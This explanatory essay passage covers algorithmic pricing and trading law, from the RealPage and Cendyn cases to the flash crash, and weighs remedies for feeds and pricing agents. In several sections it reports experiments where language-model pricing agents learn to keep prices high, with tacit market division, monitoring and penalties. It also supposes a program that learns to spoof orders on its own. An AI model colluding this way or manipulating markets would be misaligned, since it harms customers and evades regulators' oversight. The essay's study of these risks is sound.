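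Renters sued separately. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented from landlords using the software between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has given final approval. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The landlords in the renters' settlements deny wrongdoing, and the settlements don't decide whether they made an illegal agreement.

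### The same hotel software in two courts

Two appeals courts have considered hotel-pricing software from a company called Cendyn, and the results differed.

Las Vegas hotels adopted Cendyn's pricing software one after another over about a decade. Guests sued, but on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and they didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that competitors may independently buy the same advice, even if each knows that the others have bought it. The judges compared the software to a market research firm that tells several hotels what guests like. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

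The comparison with market research is the weakest part of the opinion, because a pricing program can respond when the hotel next door cuts its prices and a report on guests' sleeping habits can't. The judges reasoned that each hotel had as much incentive to compete after buying the software as before. That may be wrong if hotels behave like German petrol stations, whose margins rose only where competing stations had all adopted pricing software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from the *rule of reason*, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

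The Atlantic City guests, by contrast, alleged that the software processed each casino-hotel's private prices and occupancy "along with" those of its competitors. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations, and that Cendyn told them to override it only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did. A Cendyn executive had advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". In July 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was enough to infer an agreement, and sent the case back to the lower court.

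The high room prices looked especially suspicious because casino-hotels earn most of their money from gambling, so an empty room also means lost gambling revenue. Yet the plaintiffs said that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges wrote that, besides collusion, "we can think of no other explanation" for keeping prices up.

The software may have kept prices high without any agreement, as programs did in experiments by Calvano and others. It may also have predicted demand badly, or put too little weight on what guests spend in the casino. The court had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, and it told them they would face a higher burden later. If the evidence shows that the hotels' private data never mixed, the plaintiffs will lose much of their case for an agreement.

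Lawyers disagree about how much the Third Circuit's ruling changed. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it lowered the bar for plaintiffs, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict between the courts that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. The conflict is narrower than the outcomes suggest, because the judges in the Las Vegas case said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information. They also did not decide what happens when a firm lets a third party make binding pricing decisions.

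The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a person may not collect competitors' confidential pricing strategies and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The test works well for a shared adviser, but it doesn't help when two programs only watch each other's public prices.

### Programs that learn alone

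No American case seems to have held sellers liable because their separate programs learned to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", but these may not legally count as cartels under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Lawyers may start to look for antitrust evidence in the prompts given to AI agents. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini models decide how much of each of two products to make, using prompts that didn't mention coordination. When the prompt was about efficiency, each model took over one product after two rounds. When it was about dominating the competitor, the models had only partly specialized after five rounds.

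The experiment ran only ten rounds per prompt, and dividing up the products could have been efficient rather than collusive. Even if the division was collusive, two owners who separately ask for efficiency have not agreed on anything. Jain and Kiran therefore want companies to disclose their pricing prompts and test them in simulations before use, and want regulators to say when similar prompts create a legal risk.

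### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) changed the state's antitrust law from 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. This very broad definition doesn't distinguish public from private data, and it could arguably cover two shopkeepers who each show the same chatbot the other's prices.

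Using such an algorithm is illegal only when people use or distribute it as part of a conspiracy, or when they coerce somebody into adopting its recommendations (the law doesn't define coercion). Because of these limits, the law may prohibit little that wasn't already illegal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*. An early draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but legislators removed that provision, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

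The change to court procedure may matter more. Plaintiffs in California now have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but don't have to rule out that each seller acted alone. This helps plaintiffs who can see high prices but not the code that sets them. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

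New York went further, but only for rents. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and was the first state ban on setting rents by algorithm, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software with a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

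1. It collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords.
2. It analyses them, for instance by training an algorithm on them.
3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

A landlord who sets rents on such software's advice "knowingly or with reckless disregard" is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof that landlords had any understanding with each other. Because the wording covers recklessness as well as knowledge, a landlord who suspects where the recommendations come from and chooses not to ask is taking a legal risk.

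The New York law also seems stricter than the federal settlement with RealPage. It covers historical prices as well as current ones, and makes no exception for data over a year old. A New York landlord could therefore break the law by using software that the settlement allows RealPage to offer. The law's literal wording might even cover a landlord's own program that gathers two competitors' advertised rents, although a court could decide that this isn't collecting data "from" them.

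RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that New York's law violates the First Amendment by banning advice. New York asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. The two sides were still arguing in April, when RealPage cited a new Supreme Court decision against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy (Dixon, 2026, *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge*). If RealPage wins, other states will find it harder to regulate pricing recommendations.

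### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" between competitors. The EU's Court of Justice defined concerted practices in 1972 as coordination, short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

This may require little contact. In *Eturas*, a 2016 case, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies through the system's messaging that it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to do so. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting or reporting it to the authorities. But the authorities couldn't simply assume that every agency had read the message.

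European law covers some silent cooperation through a shared platform that might be hard to prove as an agreement in America, but it still requires direct or indirect contact between firms. The Court of Justice has long accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct, which fairly describes what two separate programs do when they learn from public prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that a company remains liable for an algorithm under its control, but this only stops the company from blaming its software for conduct that was already illegal.

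The table shows how each law would probably treat the same high price, depending on how the sellers reached it.

| How the price arose | US Sherman Act | California | New York, for rents | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers agreed, then wrote code | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| A shared adviser pooled their private data | Illegal if a court infers an agreement | The same, but easier to plead; also illegal with coercion | Illegal if knowing or reckless | Probably illegal if the sellers knew |
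| They bought the same software, which kept their data apart | Lawful by itself | Lawful without conspiracy or coercion | Probably lawful | Lawful by itself |
| Separate programs learned from public prices | Lawful | Lawful | Unclear | Lawful |

### Judging the software directly

Two academic proposals would let regulators act in the last of these situations. Both rely on the fact that a program, unlike a manager, can be tested.

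In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes banning certain pricing rules outright. He argues that the essence of collusion is a strategy that rewards competitors for high prices and punishes them for low ones. Courts look for communication between managers because they can't observe a manager's strategy directly. With software, they could examine the code or test it on invented data.

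In the two-seller example, a tester would show the program a history in which both sellers charged 5.50, then drop the competitor's price to 4.38. A program that cuts its own price sharply, holds it down for a while and then returns to 5.50 appears to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues used nearly the same test on their programs. Harrington suggests that researchers decide which rules to ban by letting programs learn in simulated markets and looking for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then check that banning those features lowers prices.

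The main difficulty is that competitive sellers also respond to price cuts. A ban on matching a competitor's lower price would hurt the customers it was meant to protect, so regulators would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. The test could also miss programs that keep prices high in other ways. In Lee's experiments, Gemini seldom responded to a new undercut in the next round, yet prices stayed well above the competitive level. Nobody can read a language model's pricing strategy from its code, so testers would have to test it on many price histories and could still miss important ones.

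Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes an audit that uses the data a seller's program recorded while running, without examining the program's strategy. The audit checks for *regret*, the extra profit the seller could have earned by consistently charging something else in the same circumstances. If there was almost none, the seller was plausibly not colluding.

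Suppose both sellers charged 5.50 for a year. Each could have earned 22.78 a round instead of 20.25 by charging about 4.38 while the other stayed at 5.50. The regret is 2.53 a round, so both fail. If both had charged 4, neither could have earned more by changing its price, and both would pass. The auditor doesn't need to find an agreement or a punishment, and can test each seller separately.

However, the audit depends heavily on the seller's costs. A seller who charges 5.50 when a competitor also charges 5.50 has no regret if each unit costs 3.25 to supply instead of 1. Hartline and Zhang acknowledge in a 2025 follow-up that sellers could pass by pretending to have higher costs, and suggest that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry. Reasonable costs would be easier to establish for petrol, which has a wholesale price, than for a hotel room.

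A seller can also fail the audit through incompetence. The GPT sellers in Lee's study charged more than the monopoly price and lost money by it, which looks more like a mistake than a scheme. Customers overpay either way, so a regulator might be right to order the owner to fix the algorithm, but punishing the owner as a conspirator would be harsh. Turner's objection also applies here, because the audit measures profit as though the competitor would not have reacted to a lower price. A seller who kept its price high because it correctly expected a price war would fail.

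### Spoofing and the proof of intent

Spoofing is an offence in trading law that depends almost entirely on the trader's intent. Congress banned it by name in July 2010, two months after the flash crash, and made the intent to cancel an order part of the definition. Traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, so the number of cancellations is weak evidence of spoofing.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove intent from the instructions a trader gave for the software. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial under the new US ban on spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. The programmer who built Coscia's software testified that Coscia had wanted some of its orders to act as decoys. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

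Software developers are harder to convict. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Navinder Sarao, with helping Sarao to spoof. At the 2019 trial the judge threw out a conspiracy charge, the jury couldn't agree on the others, and the government dropped the case. Thakkar had written what Sarao ordered, and prosecutors needed to show that he also knew and shared Sarao's purpose.

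A program that learned to spoof by itself would be a harder case still. It might learn that placing large orders and then cancelling them is profitable, even though its owner had asked only for profit and its developer had never heard of the tactic. Its orders could mislead other traders as much as Coscia's did, but no human would have intended the cancellations.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can treat an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason for it. They don't have to prove that the trader intended to mislead, though EU rules require criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

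### Duties to control a program

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, doesn't depend on intent either. It applies to brokers that have direct access to a stock exchange or let customers trade through their access. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must control these safeguards themselves and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

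Knight Capital was the first firm that the SEC penalized under this rule, and it paid $12 million. Nobody suspected Knight of losing its money on purpose, but the SEC faulted it for having no adequate check on orders just before they left for the exchange, no limit that would stop trading when losses mounted, and no written procedure requiring a second person to review the installation of new code. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

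The EU imposes similar duties through Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, set trading limits, monitor trading as it happens and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, so a firm can't defend itself just by showing that its program followed instructions. Firms that use algorithms to act as market makers must normally keep offering to buy and sell for an agreed part of the day, a duty that nobody had in the E-mini market in 2010.

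Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and the trader dismissed a warning about the rest. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. Two British regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million in 2024 for weak controls.

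A regulator can enforce such duties before anything goes wrong by checking whether a firm has a limit and whether it works, while an investigator looking for intent has to wait for the harm and then reconstruct what people were thinking. The duties also apply whether the problem comes from old code, a typing error or a strategy that a program learned by itself, and they give one identifiable firm a reason to look for problems. American antitrust law has no such general duty for pricing software, so a petrol station can install a program without testing how it responds to competitors.

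Duties of control are less effective, though, when every firm's system stays within its own limits. Waddell & Reed's order in 2010 was neither a typing error nor, as far as anyone has shown, more than the firm could afford, so a simple check on size and credit would probably have let it through. The American rule also wouldn't apply to such an order, because it covers only securities and the E-mini is a future. The CFTC proposed direct duties for algorithmic futures traders in 2015 but withdrew the plan in 2020. It now requires exchanges to have rules against disruptive electronic trading and lets them decide most of the details. The EU's wording about disorderly markets fits the 2010 sale better, but a regulator would still have to show that the seller should have foreseen how other firms' programs would react.

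### Who paid for the crash of 2010

People whose shares sold at the bottom bore much of the loss. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that September that the crash had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. She calculated that if those shares sold for an average of 10% less than their closing price, the investors lost more than $200 million.

The exchanges then redistributed some of the losses when they chose which trades to cancel. Suppose two people each sold 100 shares that had been worth $40 at 2:40 p.m. One sold at $15, more than 60% below the earlier price, so the exchange cancelled the sale and returned the shares. The other sold at $17, which was less than 60% below, so the sale stood and the seller lost $2,300. Cancellation also hurt some buyers. A trader who had bought at $15 and resold at $30 could have the purchase cancelled but still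 have to deliver the shares.

The authorities based the amount they recovered from Sarao on his own trading profits, which were far smaller than these losses. Regulators identified no rule that Waddell & Reed's sale had broken, and they brought no case against the firm. An injured investor would also have had little chance of winning a suit against it, because securities fraud requires proof of intent or something close to it, and American courts rarely let people sue a stranger for negligence when they have lost only money.

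## How the label changes the remedy

A court can make a company pay for a harm without preventing the next one. People tend to choose a preventive remedy that fits their label for the case. Those who see misuse want to restrict and prosecute bad users, while those who see misalignment want to change the system's objective or training. Those who see a mistake want better testing, automatic safety limits and a gradual launch, and those who see a structural risk want new rules for everyone in the market.

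Researchers have tested many of these remedies, though often only in simulations or for a few weeks.

### Restricting bad users

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use them, and limit dangerous abilities to vetted users. These measures can work well against plainly harmful requests. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%.

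Filters on user requests fail when the request looks ordinary. A gas station owner who asks pricing software for more profit, or an investor who asks a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, wants what thousands of honest customers want. Prosecution is also limited, because it requires that someone broke a law. It can also be very slow. Navinder Sarao was arrested almost five years after the flash crash.

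### Changing what a feed optimizes

A company that considers its feed misaligned can rank posts by something other than engagement, such as what people say they want to see. When Milli and colleagues simulated this for Twitter users, the posts shown were less angry but contained about as many attacks on the other party. Breaking ties in favour of posts without such attacks greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

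People rarely tell a platform what they want. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that lets them do so while they scroll. About 49% of what its users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% for people whose controls were outside the feed. One person in the second group forgot that the controls existed. But the system's users did not rate their time as significantly better spent. The sample seems to have been small, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

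Another option is *bridging*, which means favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related ideas for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it grows in the United States in an average two and a half years. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't detectably change.

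The alternative closest to ranking by cross-party agreement replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. By itself, it had no significant effect on polarization. Two other alternatives did have a significant effect. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage, and the other added news from 95 credible sources. All five estimates were in the same direction, so the trial gives better evidence that some change in ranking helps than that any particular change is best.

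The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed one reader's feed at a time. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, since politicians and publishers would then write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but the new ranking objective is still a proxy, so some of them would probably also learn to write posts that score well without being constructive.

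### Limiting exposure to the feed

Time caps and notification limits reduce how long an optimizer can act on each person without changing its objective. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with a total of 1,491 participants. Cutting down on social media reduced depression symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Some of it may come from participants' expectations, because they knew they were cutting down.

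Spending less time on social media improved people's mood in these trials, whereas changing the ranking in the ranking trial made people slightly less hostile to their political opponents but had no detectable effect on their well-being. A company worried about political hostility and one worried about depressed teenagers may therefore need different remedies, even if both call their feeds misaligned.

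Most trials of quitting social media last one to three weeks. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that these trials measure the effect of quitting after years of use, while many parents want to know whether a child should join at all. If joining does lasting damage, three weeks away won't undo it, and the trial will understate the harm. A short trial can also overstate the benefit of quitting if people enjoy the novelty and then return to their usual mood.

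Surveys cover longer periods of use but can't establish causes. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of pupils in Bradford, England, estimates what would happen if none of them used social media for more than three hours a day. The share with clinical-level symptoms of anxiety or depression would fall from 10.7% to 9.45%, or about 13 fewer pupils in a school of 1,000. A real cap would achieve less if some teenagers scroll more because they are already unhappy.

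Families also have to be able to live with a limit. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), which the British government commissioned, interviewed 309 teenagers and their parents before and after a one-month trial. Some families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some blocked social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some deleted the apps. Families found the overnight block easiest to enforce and most consistently good for sleep, although many teenagers scrolled earlier or later instead. The 15-minute cap had the lowest compliance, partly because it cut off conversations. Meta's settlement with the states avoids that complaint by not counting messages towards its two-hour limit.

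These reports come from volunteers, some of whom switched to a restriction they found easier, so the reports can't show which limit works best. Also, the teenagers' friends had no restrictions, which probably made the teenagers feel more left out than they would under a universal rule.

Switching notifications off altogether may be worse than reducing them. In a two-week experiment that Nicholas Fitz and colleagues published in 2019, people who received their phone notifications in three daily batches felt more in control and were in a better mood. Those who received none became more anxious about missing something.

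Reminders to stop scrolling can backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. The recommender had apparently been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and it learned from the campaign to show them more. Meta's compulsory notices probably won't have this effect as long as its ranking system doesn't learn from them.

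Limiting exposure may also help some chatbot users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports both effects from a randomized experiment in which people stopped using AI assistants. It tested AI assistants as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding flattery.

### Tests, safety limits and staged launches

Automatic limits can catch part of a mistake. In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of a trader's accidental order but let through the other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the size of the order the trader intended, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

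A staged launch fails when harm appears only after several companies adopt the system. Suppose a regulator had let one petrol station in each two-station German market install pricing software, then watched its margins for a year. The study by Assad and colleagues suggests that margins would not have risen, so the regulator might well have approved the software for everyone. Margins would then have risen once the second station installed it.

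### Changing the rules for pricing agents

People who regard high prices as structural want to change the conditions in which pricing programs compete. They could require prompts that forbid collusion, encourage sellers to use different algorithms, limit the data that sellers share, or have marketplaces reward low prices. Garra (2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*) and Keppo and colleagues tested several of these changes in very similar simulated markets. The table shows how far prices were above the competitive level; negative figures mean prices were below it.

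| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agents that someone is monitoring the market | Garra | 17% | 7% |
| Tell the agents to avoid collusion | Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 57% | −29% |
| Remind the agents that lower prices sell more | Garra | 17% | −5% |
| Deduct expected damages from profits | Garra | 17% | 2% |
| Add a third seller that sets random prices | Garra | 17% | −4% |
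| Hide one seller's past prices from the other | Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 7% |
| Replace one language model with a Q-learning program | Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 2% to 8% |
| Replace one language model with a smaller version | Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 21% |

Prompts had the least consistent effects. The instruction to avoid collusion worked on GPT-5-mini, but Garra's warning left DeepSeek-V3.1's prices above the competitive level. The warning had less effect than replacing one ordinary business prompt with another that included a reminder that lower prices increase sales. Garra ran each combination only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

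A written ban on collusion barely reduced it in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), reported in *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms decided how much of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over one product. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion was 3.10 without the ban and 3.02 with it. An owner could also delete such a ban from the AI's instructions, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check for it.

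Penalties worked better. Garra's simulated regulator reduced each seller's profit to

π − φ*X*

where π is the profit from sales, φ is the probability that the regulator detects the high prices, and *X* is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only the reduced profit, but their prices fell almost to the competitive level. A real regulator would first have to estimate the competitive price.

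Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested penalties, using a monitor that could warn, fine or suspend firms. Average collusion fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. However, the monitor penalized the same signs of market division that determined the collusion score, so although the firms responded to the fines, the lower scores don't prove that customers got a better deal.

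Limits on shared data look promising, but they have to target the right data. Rental records show a landlord both what competitors charge and what tenants will pay. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which restricting data about consumers harmed those consumers when firms competed, so a broad ban could do harm as well as good.

Requiring competing firms to use different algorithms seems less practical, because only some combinations lower prices. A regulator would have to know which combinations work and then tell each firm which software to buy.

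Marketplaces could make undercutting more rewarding. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showing that a platform can disrupt collusion by steering customers to cheaper sellers. In the earlier two-seller example, if better placement on the site doubled the one-time gain from undercutting a price of 5.50, sustaining that price would require a discount factor of 0.69 instead of 0.53. Sellers who change prices daily usually have a discount factor above 0.69, so the reward would have to be much larger to disrupt their collusion.

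A marketplace that earns commission may also prefer high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a model can describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices high, so reading the agents' stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

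### Price bands and trading halts

After the 2010 crash, US stock exchanges first introduced a pause for individual shares, then replaced it with *price bands* from 2013. These stop a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit for large companies is normally 5% in either direction. If sellers offer shares at the lowest permitted price for 15 seconds and nobody buys them all, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture's shares, which fell from about $40 to one cent in 2010, could not have traded below about $38 without a pause.

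*Market-wide halts* stop trading in all shares. When the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The thresholds were looser in 2010, and the flash crash did not trigger them.

The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it can't and shouldn't reverse a fall that reflects bad news.

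Price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Funds that hold many shares normally trade close to the value of those shares, because arbitrageurs profit from any gap. With so much of the market paused or disorderly, arbitrage became riskier, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

A halt can also make investors sell earlier. If they expect trading to stop after a 7% fall, some will hurry to sell at 6%, which pushes the market towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

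A striking real example comes from China, where a rule introduced in January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The fall also had other causes, including worries about China's currency, and the two thresholds were close together. The American rule may be less prone to this problem. An industry working group that reviewed the March 2020 halts concluded that they had worked as intended.

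### Treating the wrong cause

Sarao was guilty of spoofing and prosecutors were right to charge him, but convicting him did not address the loss of buyers in a falling market. The 1,278 trading pauses of August 2015 came four months after his arrest. Fortunately, the exchanges had introduced price bands before anyone publicly blamed him. There would have been much less reason to introduce them if regulators had accepted spoofing as the full explanation in 2010.

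Treating high prices as misalignment could raise them further. The usual remedy would be to train or instruct each pricing agent to serve its owner better. Most owners would want an agent that values future profits, but in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairs of such agents charged more than pairs of short-sighted ones. By the experiment's demand formula, each DeepSeek agent that valued future profits earned nearly 50% more than a short-sighted one.

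With GPT-5-mini, the same change more than doubled the average price, from 1.05 to 2.31. Aligning a model more closely with its owner can't protect customers whose interests are not part of the objective.

### When one company could have acted alone

People can also make the opposite error and call a harm structural when one company could have reduced it. A social network might say that a less engaging feed would only send its users to a rival. Stray and colleagues' trial gives some idea of how much changing the ranking affects use. The alternative rankings reduced desktop use by about 22 seconds per person per day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X.

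On these figures, X did not need to wait for its competitors. Facebook's loss might grow if users who preferred the old feed left over time, or if the effect were larger on phones. But Facebook can run the same test on millions of people, so it should have to show how many users it would lose before it blames competition. Zuckerberg's reported refusal to accept a material loss of MSI was one company's decision, whatever its rivals were doing.

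Meta's settlement with the states handles this better, because only its stricter limits depend on what rival apps do.

In pricing, the marketplace may be the company that could act alone. Two small sellers may each have good reason not to cut prices first, but the marketplace that lists them can change how it ranks their offers without asking either.
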